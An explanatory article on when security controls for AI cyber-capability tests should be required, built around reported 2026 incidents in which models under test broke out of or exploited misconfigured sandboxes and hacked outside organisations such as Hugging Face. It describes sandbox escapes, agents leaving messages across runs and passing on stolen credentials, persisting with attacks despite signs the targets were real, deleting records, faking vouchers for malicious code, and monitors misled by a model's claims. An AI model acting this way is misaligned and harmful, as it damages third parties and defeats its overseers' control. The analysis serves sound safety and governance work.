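# When security controls for dangerous-capability testing should be required, and whether AI labs were late

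## What dangerous-capability tests are and how a test can cause harm

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something seriously harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack or help a person make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests during training and again before release, and use the results to decide what protection a model needs. Governments also run them. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 and, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, in fields including cyber security, chemistry and biology. Specialists usually call these tests "evaluations" or "evals", terms that also cover harmless tests of skills such as arithmetic or translation.

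Developers define which capabilities they consider dangerous in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. The threshold is high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A test that goes wrong can harm outsiders on a much smaller scale. This hardly mattered while models were poor hackers, but in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models under test got past their isolation and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The question of when a developer must put protections around a test has since become one for lawmakers as well as engineers.

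### From a quiz to a simulated company network

Cyber tests differ greatly in how closely they resemble a real attack. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) contains a typical range. The least realistic tests are multiple-choice questions about computer security. Capture-the-flag challenges are more realistic: the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. In the most realistic tests, the model writes an exploit, a program that turns a software flaw into a working attack, and an automatic grader runs it against the target to check whether it works.

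A quiz cannot hurt anyone, but more advanced tests usually need an agent, a model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a browser. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a testing network of nine countries and the European Union, describes an agent as running in a loop. The model issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, without a person approving each one.

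One example is AISI's test "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network. The agent is told to attack the network, given a connection to it and a set of tools, and left to work alone. A complete attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. The score is the number of steps completed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results for runs of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

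The average of 22 steps is limited evidence about real attacks, because the simulated network has no defenders who fight back and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. Every test of this kind is a stand-in for something nobody wants to try for real. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lays out the reasoning that links the two. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Making one requires starting with a feared harm, breaking it down into tasks that a tester can measure, and showing that those tasks are good indicators of real-world skill.

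That last obligation favours realistic tests. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 898 cases from real software. In each, the agent starts from an input that triggers a bug and must build a working exploit. AISI plans simulated networks with active monitoring and incident response, because undefended ones are becoming too easy to show differences between the strongest models. A test that is closer to real software and real networks gives a more useful score, but more of what the agent does in it would also work outside the test.

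*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) distinguishes "uplift", the help a model gives a human attacker, from "autonomy", what an agent can complete by itself. In a human uplift study, volunteers attempt a task with the model, and the tester compares them with people who have only, say, internet search. The volunteers can decline to act on what the model tells them. An autonomy test has no such person, so any barrier between the agent's commands and the outside world must be built into the test.

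### Why testers reduce refusals

If a customer asks a released model to break into a company's network, the model will normally refuse. Developers train it to decline harmful requests, and separate filters called classifiers can block requests or answers that get past this training. These safeguards protect the public, but they interfere with testing because a model that refuses a task scores zero on it even if it could have done the task.

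Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the technical document that accompanies the release) gives an example. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of the company's cyber tests. With safeguards on, the two models performed comparably, so a tester who had left the safeguards on would have missed the improvement.

So testers reduce refusals by weakening a model's training or filters against harmful requests, which lets its full ability show. They may switch off the classifiers, or use a "helpful-only" version of the model that lacks the training to refuse. *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test run without the usual classifiers to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities". The upper limit matters because users can find phrasings that get around refusals, and anyone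 with a copy of the model's files can train them away. A developer that has only seen its model with the filters on knows little about what the model could do if it were stolen.

Removing refusals is one part of what NAAIMES calls capability elicitation. Testers also reword instructions, increase the amount of reasoning the model does and vary the number of attempts, because a weak effort can badly underestimate what a model can do. Even a thorough test establishes only a minimum. OpenAI's framework describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework, objects that the whole point of testing is to find an upper bound. Both are correct, so a tester who wants to get near the upper bound has a reason to keep giving the model more tools, time and freedom. In AISI's trials, Mythos Preview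 was still improving when its runs reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

All this makes each run of a test riskier than a run in ordinary use. A malicious customer has to get an attack past the model's refusals and the developer's filters, while a tester removes both, tells the agent to attack and lets it work for hours. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in which the testers deliberately left the open internet available, so that agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' classifiers. AISI called such choices common practice among testers and stressed that the public does not get the models in that form. It is less clear whether a test is riskier in total, since it may consist of about a hundred runs controlled by specialists, while a released model serves millions of people.

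A test can cause harm without anyone intending it, because agents find shortcuts. NAAIMES lists several that testers already know: searching for the answers online, disabling checks that fail, and picking up solution files left in the test environment. In a quiz, a shortcut makes the score unreliable, but an agent with attack tools, reduced refusals and a route to the internet may break into someone else's computer if that is the shortest way to the flag.

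### The four groups of test controls

Test controls are the measures that protect outsiders while a model is being trained or tested. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of its work with outside testers and named four areas in which it would set expectations: "isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and stop conditions". Nearly every measure that experts propose fits into one of these areas, if credential handling is taken to include permissions in general.

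Isolation limits what the agent can reach, usually by means of a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, runs each trial in a temporary container (a sealed-off software environment) that keeps destructive operations away from the host machine. The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, which separates a system from outside networks and, in the strict sense of the term, does so physically. Other arrangements are less strict. For example, a developer may cut a sandbox off from the internet but still let it fetch software packages through an internal server, as OpenAI did in its tests. Isolation is therefore a matter of degree, and it matters which connections remain.

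Permissions determine what the agent may do with the systems and data it can reach, including which accounts it can use, which files it can change, and which passwords and keys it holds. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends narrow trust boundaries and short-lived credentials. A key that expires within an hour is of little use to an agent that takes it somewhere unexpected.

Monitoring shows people what the agent is doing. The best evidence comes from the machines themselves, since an agent's own report of its work may be wrong. The containers in *AgentCanary*, for example, let testers check what changed. Timing also matters, and AISI distinguishes general security monitoring, which detects unusual traffic after the fact, from monitoring that follows a test as it runs and can block an action immediately.

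The means to stop a run include ways to end the agent's process, disconnect its machines and withdraw its access, along with a decision made beforehand about when to use them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" the systems it covers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

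None of the four controls does much alone. Art Gilliland, who runs the identity-security firm Delinea, asked in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* whether anyone would notice an agent using its access, and whether they could cut it off before it did damage. His firm sells products in this area, but his reasoning holds regardless. A stop button is useless if nobody knows that anything is wrong, and so is an alarm that rings in an empty office on a Saturday. All these controls should prevent or cut short a containment failure, in which a model under training or test reaches systems that nobody authorised it to reach.

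### Protecting outsiders, users and the model's files

The words "safeguards" and "security" cause confusion here, because developers also use them for protections with other aims. Deployment safeguards protect against misuse or misbehaviour once a model is in users' hands. Weight security protects a model's files against theft. (The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model.)

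A classifier that blocks a customer's request for attack code is a deployment safeguard. It does not prevent theft of the weights, and it offers no protection during a test in which the testers have switched it off. Encryption of a stored model is a weight-security measure. OpenAI encrypted one of its research prototypes in July 2026 and closed it to its researchers, which makes the files harder to steal. But a developer has to decrypt a model to run it, and the encryption then places no limit on what the model does. A rule that ends a run as soon as the agent contacts an address outside the simulated network is a test control. It does not apply when customers use the model, and stealing the weights by another route does not trigger it. Some measures serve two purposes. For example, limits on outgoing traffic can contain an agent and also make it harder to smuggle weights out.

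Developers' documents draw parts of this distinction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* records that the company's Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against misuse, safeguards against misaligned behaviour by the model, and security controls under separate headings. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under its AI Safety Level 3 Deployment and Security Standard, whose title names both deployment and security. A company could filter every customer request and closely guard its weights, and still test its models on machines with open internet access.

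### Testing before the capability is known

Safety frameworks mostly work through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which further safeguards are required. OpenAI's framework has two, High and the more severe Critical. Thresholds reserve the heavy precautions for the models that need them, but using them to decide when tests need strict controls is circular. The controls are required once a model has shown a dangerous capability, and it can show one only if somebody runs it.

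Suppose a developer has a new model whose hacking ability is still unknown, and whose predecessor fell short of the threshold. The developer tests it under the controls that were adequate for the predecessor, with refusals reduced and tools supplied, as a good test requires. If the new model turns out to be far more capable, the developer finds out only once the test is under way, with controls suited to a weaker model. Progress has been fast enough to make this a realistic worry. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, and about a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. AISI has conceded that it fell behind in this way. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider.

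In January 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, argued in its essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a check just before release comes too late for harm that arises in training or in a company's internal use. The essay points out that society requires strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology long before anyone deploys the results. The comparison holds only partly, because a virologist usually has some idea which pathogens are in the laboratory, whereas a developer may not know what a new model can do. That uncertainty could be a reason for more caution with models, or a reason not to require high-security facilities for every model that might prove harmless.

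Developers can partly avoid this circularity. They can extrapolate from earlier models, test unfinished versions during training, or begin with the quiz and go on to live exploits only if the answers are worrying. These forecasts can miss a jump in ability, but they are better than nothing. A threshold's reliability depends on them and on the tests themselves. *Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists, treats better risk evaluation as a precondition for any framework that meaningfully binds a developer.

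Strict controls on every test from the start would remove the circularity entirely, but they have drawbacks. Cutting off the internet can make a test less like a real attack, and OpenAI said it tightened its infrastructure in July 2026 "at the cost of research velocity". James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, said in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* that society has not yet agreed on how much speed to give up for safety.

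The dispute is therefore about the trigger, the event or condition that should make a control compulsory. A capability trigger would require strict isolation for a test like The Last Ones once a model had completed a set number of steps. An activity trigger would require it from the first run, because the test gives attack tools to an agent with reduced refusals. A rule could also take effect at a stage of development, such as when a company's staff begin to use a model internally, or on a date set by statute.

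## The containment failures of 2026 and the controls that were missing

Between January and July 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI ran one of these tests and AISI ran another. The others took place in environments set up by Irregular, an outside testing firm. In every case except AISI's, the models broke into systems belonging to outsiders.

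Most of what is known comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three breaches, and its September assessment adds a fourth. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) gives some details of the harm from the fourth. Less information is available about the other two developers' cases. Meta confirmed its case to the press, as Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports, and Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* adds details from unnamed sources. Google's case appears in a news story that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog.

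The Hugging Face breach has the best outside confirmation. Hugging Face, the victim, published its own account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It later reconstructed the dates, which Dubach summarises on a personal website, and they match OpenAI's.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Harm to outsiders | Control at issue | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, after about 2 days; OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July, after 9 days | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Intrusion into live systems; loss of credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories | Isolation (overcome); stopping the run | OpenAI |
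| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August, after 6 to 8 months | 9 September | Administrator access to an outside system, altered settings, exposure of personal information | Isolation (misconfigured); monitoring | Anthropic, SecurityWeek |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model | Earliest in April | Anthropic, 23–24 July, after 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 30 July | Breaches of three organisations; malicious software on 15 systems | Isolation (misconfigured); monitoring | Anthropic |
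| OpenAI models tested by Irregular | Unclear | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August | Breach of a real website | Isolation (misconfigured) | OpenAI |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August | Breach of one company and changes to its internal systems | Isolation (misconfigured) | Reuters, Mann |
| Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | After the August disclosures | Breaches of three companies | Isolation (probably misconfigured) | Willison |
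| AISI's test of seven models | 25–28 July | AISI's security team, 28 July, after up to 3 days | 4 August | None found by AISI | Isolation (internet left on deliberately); monitoring | AISI |

### Three ways in which isolation failed

The Hugging Face case was the only one in which the models overcame a barrier that their testers had put in place. OpenAI's test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the models got out by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. They were looking for the solutions to their test and guessed that Hugging Face might host them. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards.

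The agents ran code on 41 "workers" of Hugging Face's live dataset service. In under 13 hours, they went from access to one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked machines). They also misused a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and a user's account at another service that OpenAI does not name. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform, which many companies download and build on.

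A rule requiring a sandbox without internet access would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had one. The company concluded that no single control should be relied on. It now requires two independent layers of network isolation for its riskiest tests, so that one unknown flaw is no longer enough to break containment.

Anthropic's models had no such barrier to overcome. All four of its incidents happened in capture-the-flag challenges. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with its testing partner. In the most serious of the three cases disclosed in July, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and attacked it. It obtained credentials and access to a database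 with several hundred rows of live data.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

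According to Anthropic, these three models used only basic techniques. The January breach involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which is worse at hacking than the Mythos models. So a badly isolated test could harm outsiders before the most capable models existed.

AISI's case differed because the institute had chosen to provide internet access. It was comparing two simulated networks and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for the code, which a human maintainer rejected. AISI says some of the actions had limited real-world effects but that it found no resulting harm. The sandbox protecting AISI's own systems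 held, and no agent tried to break out of it.

AISI's ten runs out of 122 are about 8%. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or roughly one in 23,500. These rates can't be compared directly because AISI gave every agent an open internet connection and counted failed break-in attempts as well as successful ones. Anthropic's total covers all runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and its incidents include only successful break-ins.

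The Record likewise separates OpenAI's "genuine sandbox escape" from the misconfigurations at Irregular and the internet access that AISI allowed. These problems need different remedies. A sandbox escape calls for stronger and overlapping barriers, while a misconfiguration requires checking, before the test starts, that the machines are offline. Testers who leave the internet on deliberately have to decide whether the test needs it. AISI now treats internet access as something to justify each time.

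A single developer can have more than one of these problems. OpenAI had given agents in a training run limited web access, and on 26 May they used it to create a repository on Hugging Face with other people's credentials. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach of Hugging Face.

### The testing firm that the labs had in common

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is based in Tel Aviv. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Irregular's website also names Google as a customer, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’ that led to Meta*.

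Developers have good reasons to hire such a firm. Anthropic says outside partners offer more varied tests than it could build alone, and an independent assessment. But when several developers use the same firm, a fault in its environments can affect all of them. An Irregular spokesperson attributed the Meta breach to the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed. OpenAI's second case also closely resembles one of Anthropic's. According to OpenAI, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real website.

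The disclosures add up to about nine outside organisations breached in Irregular's tests. The true number could be lower, since OpenAI's model and Claude Opus 4.7 may have attacked the same company, which neither developer named. It could also be higher. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular gave no total when it published the findings of its own investigation in August, and wrote of "several" and "a handful" of cases. The firm argued that the public cases came from "a single evaluation scenario" and were not materially separate incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents.

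The developers differ in how much blame they accept. Meta's spokesperson attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to a news report quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. It conceded that either company could have prevented the breaches, or made them less likely, by checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

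### Shared logins, vague limits and impossible tasks

Some agents had wider permissions than their work required. Many of OpenAI's test runs, which should have been independent, used the same login to an internal server. Agents used this login to leave messages for agents in other runs, so agents in one run could use what agents in another had discovered, including a stolen password. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs in early July, but within days the agents had found another way to leave messages.

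The limits on where agents could go were also unclear. Anthropic did not specify in any of its four prompts which systems were part of the exercise. AISI had not told its agents to stay away from real people, because it thought models trained to behave well might not need such instructions.

Anthropic ran an approximate test of whether clearer instructions would have helped. It restarted its models partway through the recorded incidents and changed what they saw. When Opus 4.7 saw hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was less responsive. Stronger signs that it was on the real internet made it more likely to mention possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Clear limits take almost no effort to set and seem to work on some models, but they can't replace isolation.

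These experiments also led Anthropic to correct its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", largely because Claude kept stating that everything around it was simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. It now thinks that Claude interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue and acted recklessly. Anthropic also reported in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account did not mention. These changes show that a company's first report on its own incident is provisional. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

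Impossible tasks were a problem at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. OpenAI found that 198 of the tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark it was running, had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. Two of Anthropic's models turned to real companies after they had trouble reaching their fictional targets. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system after it tried and failed to abandon its task.

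An agent trained to persist will try unpermitted ways to finish a task if it has no permitted one. Checking beforehand that each task can be solved is therefore a safety measure as well as good testing practice. This check would not have been enough by itself, since some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had all the information they needed.

### Who noticed, and how late

AISI noticed its incident within three days of the first unsanctioned action, whereas Anthropic took months, mostly because of differences in monitoring. AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test machine, and the people running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Even AISI's alert came from general security monitoring that happened to pick up the problem.

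Anthropic had no alert during its four incidents, although the runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which would have given someone plenty of time to step in. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online until Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic told Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about the second OpenAI case on 29 July. Meta's confirmation followed a week later. The timing suggests that each disclosure prompted the next search, and that some of these breaches might still be unknown if Hugging Face had not caught the first one.

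Hugging Face had cut off the intruders by 13 July. It reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems started the investigation that led back to its models. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced the credentials OpenAI had found among the agents' files.

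The two other victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. A lab can't expect outsiders to detect when its tests have breached their systems.

Searching records after a test is a poor substitute for monitoring the test as it runs. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed the January breach, because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further case of similar severity. That is fairly reassuring, although the search covered only Anthropic's own records and relied on its own model to read them.

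Both developers have since tested whether their newer monitors would have caught these incidents. OpenAI says that its current system, which reads a model's written reasoning as it works, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch and block the behaviour. A separate monitor, which reads the reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. The developers ran these tests themselves, on incidents they already understood, so the results probably overstate how well the monitors would perform on new incidents.

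### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had some early warnings but kept the tests running. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access, almost eight weeks before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

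The agents' activity overloaded that server on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight on 8 July (Coordinated Universal Time) agents reached the internet again. They entered Hugging Face's systems three days later.

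Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July or understand its significance. People inside the company had the information, but it did not reach those who would have seen it as a reason to stop.

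Once organisations decided to stop testing, they moved at different speeds. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Anthropic halted every cyber test on the day it first saw signs of a problem. OpenAI stopped its active ExploitGym runs soon after investigating the 19 July alert, but it did not report until 23 July that all work with the prototype's model family had shut down. On 29 July it found one more version still running. OpenAI operates on a much larger scale than AISI, which partly explains the difference. OpenAI also had no tool for halting tests across the whole company, but it is now building one.

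OpenAI has also made pausing the default. When its new monitoring system pages staff, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The responders on 27 June knew their alarm was real, so under a similar rule they would probably have paused the run two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

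## Were the safeguards late? The critics' case and the replies

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, security specialists argued that the missing protections were ordinary and that the company should already have had them. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what counts as late. One standard is ordinary security practice, under which a control is late if competent security teams already use it for comparable work. Another is foreseeability, under which a control is late if the developer knew enough beforehand to expect the kind of harm it prevents.

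These standards can give different answers. A company that accidentally leaves test machines online falls short of ordinary practice, even if it had no reason to think its models could hurt anyone. But a company that takes every measure a good security team would take may still be late if its own tests have shown that its models can defeat those measures.

### What security specialists said was missing

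On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, four specialists criticised the company in TechCrunch's *How an OpenAI's human mistake led to the AI-powered hack* (2026), which the Hungarian news site Origo summarised. Martin Boone, a security researcher, thought it looked like human error and said it should never have happened. He would expect an isolated test environment to have no physical connection to the internet. Jake Williams, a security specialist, said a model that did what Hugging Face had documented could not have been fully isolated, and called this a huge failure of control by OpenAI. Daniel Card, a consultant, said OpenAI had not put enough effort into the test environment and its controls. Dan Guido, founder of the security firm Trail of Bits, described a containment failure while the model's safeguards were off.

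The experts were responding to OpenAI's first disclosure, which described a "highly isolated environment" where models could still install software packages through an internal server. According to Origo, most of them regarded flaws in such software as a normal risk and thought the real mistake was leaving that connection in a supposedly sealed environment.

Williams's remark would be true of any escape, so it shows that the isolation was incomplete but not that OpenAI should have known. Boone's objection is more useful because it doesn't depend on the outcome. The connection was part of the design, so an engineer could have objected to it the day OpenAI set up the environment.

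It's less clear that ordinary practice requires complete separation. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that high-security tests normally put the sandbox behind a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. He also thought the connection was unnecessary, because an agent that needs a software package could ask a person or another agent outside the sandbox to put it somewhere the first agent can read but not change. But Keirstead was describing high-security tests, and OpenAI wrote in its August report that the breach happened during "routine testing". The critics' case therefore depends partly on whether a hacking test with reduced refusals is high-security work. It seems to be, given what OpenAI was asking the models to do.

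Keirstead also complained that there seemed to be no monitoring of the environment apart from recordings of the models' output. This was overstated, since OpenAI's security tools had raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Fortune (2026), which had the advantage of reading OpenAI's report first, called the monitoring inadequate because it didn't alert the researchers running the test that their agents were attacking Hugging Face.

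OpenAI monitored the agents that helped its staff write software more closely than the agents it told to hack with their refusals reduced. Before July, it already had a system that watched the coding agents. AI News reported that this system rated the severity of each interaction within 30 minutes of its end and alerted security staff to possible problems. It had reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions in about five months. In its August report, OpenAI confirmed that such monitoring had concentrated on coding rather than research work. Another article in Fortune (2026) listed why OpenAI didn't monitor its tests better as an unanswered question.

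### Seven years of escaping agents

In August, specialists at the Black Hat security conference told reporters that agents had been leaving their test environments for years. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, said in Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* that his team had seen breakouts in 2019. A co-founder was running a prototype on his home network when it got out and began scanning other systems. Evan Peña, a co-founder of the security start-up Armadin, described an agent that tried to break out of the machine hosting a basic capture-the-flag test because it reasoned that the flag might be on the system behind that machine.

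Both men recommended treating an agent as an insider threat, like an employee who might abuse legitimate access. That means limiting its permissions and logging everything it does on the network, neither of which is new or specific to AI.

These accounts are good evidence that people who build hacking agents knew about the problem, but weaker evidence that the remedy was standard practice. Antani's 2019 prototype got out partly because of a misconfigured firewall, so his team had made the same sort of mistake as the labs. Peña said his team "had to learn" to add guardrails and rules of engagement, which suggests it learned from experience rather than from an established standard. Both companies also work in security for AI agents and benefit if the large labs look careless. Still, the labs could have asked such people, and a small team that let an agent loose on a home network in 2019 has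 a better excuse than a large company that lets one loose in 2026.

OpenAI has accepted much of this. Its August report states that attacks by groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that the basics of security matter as much as ever. OpenAI counts least privilege as one of those basics, meaning that each user or program gets only the access it needs. Many of its test runs shared a login, which clearly departed from that principle.

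The charge is even stronger for the tests in Irregular's environments. A developer doesn't need to know anything about AI to check that a machine is offline before running attack software on it, and Anthropic has conceded that such a check could have prevented its breaches. AISI's case is harder to judge, because it left internet access on for a reason and many other testers did the same. AISI was not late by the standard of common practice among AI testers, but it was late by the standard of a security team that had to supervise seven hacking agents on the open internet, because nobody was watching the runs closely enough to block an attack as it happened.

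### Critics who disagree about the danger

Antani finds the safeguards inadequate, but he is not especially worried about the models. He accused the labs of "fear-mongering" and said it was causing "a collective eye roll" among practitioners. In his view, competent people expect a determined agent to go out of bounds, and they contain it.

Others at least partly agreed. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reported that researchers who studied Hugging Face's timeline regarded the techniques as old ones that any capable human team of authorised attackers would use. They also found the attack noisy, which should make it easier to catch. A commentary on WeLiveSecurity, a security vendor's site, rejected the idea that events moved too fast for anyone to step in, and blamed people for failing to control their agents.

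Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more alarmed. In WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), he said the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model used for cyber operations. He was talking about how little human direction the attack needed, whereas the researchers in The Next Web were talking about its techniques. Both can be right, because an attack that uses old techniques can still be alarming if it needs little human direction.

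The disagreement affects how much blame the labs deserve. They had seven years to prepare if agents have been escaping since 2019, but they have more of an excuse if the July attack was something new. OpenAI has leaned towards the second account, first calling the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and later describing it as the first known case of a collective of agents attacking without authorisation. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told WVPE that describing the attack as the work of an AI acting on its own makes the company look less responsible than it was, because people had chosen to turn the safeguards off.

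Cools is right about the decision, but testers have to switch off a model's refusals to find out what it can do. He also said the model had followed its instructions, but nobody had instructed it to attack Hugging Face. Guido's description is more accurate. Removing one protection was justified, but the containment that should have made up for it was too weak.

OpenAI's own experiments suggest that it removed more safeguards than it needed to. In preliminary results from tests after the breach, the rate at which its models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. The instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds. The experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the instructions alone, or whether the models' scores suffered.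 But telling a model which systems are off limits doesn't obviously make it worse at hacking the permitted ones, so a tester could try this and still measure the model's hacking ability.

Antani's confidence may not hold for future models. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Even if they are right, that doesn't excuse the absence of ordinary controls in 2026, when several of the breaches needed only basic techniques.

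### What public tests had shown by July

A day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, addressed whether the attack was foreseeable. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the exact details would have been hard to predict, but that expert assessments and several independent benchmarks had already shown that leading models could carry out this kind of attack with their safeguards disabled.

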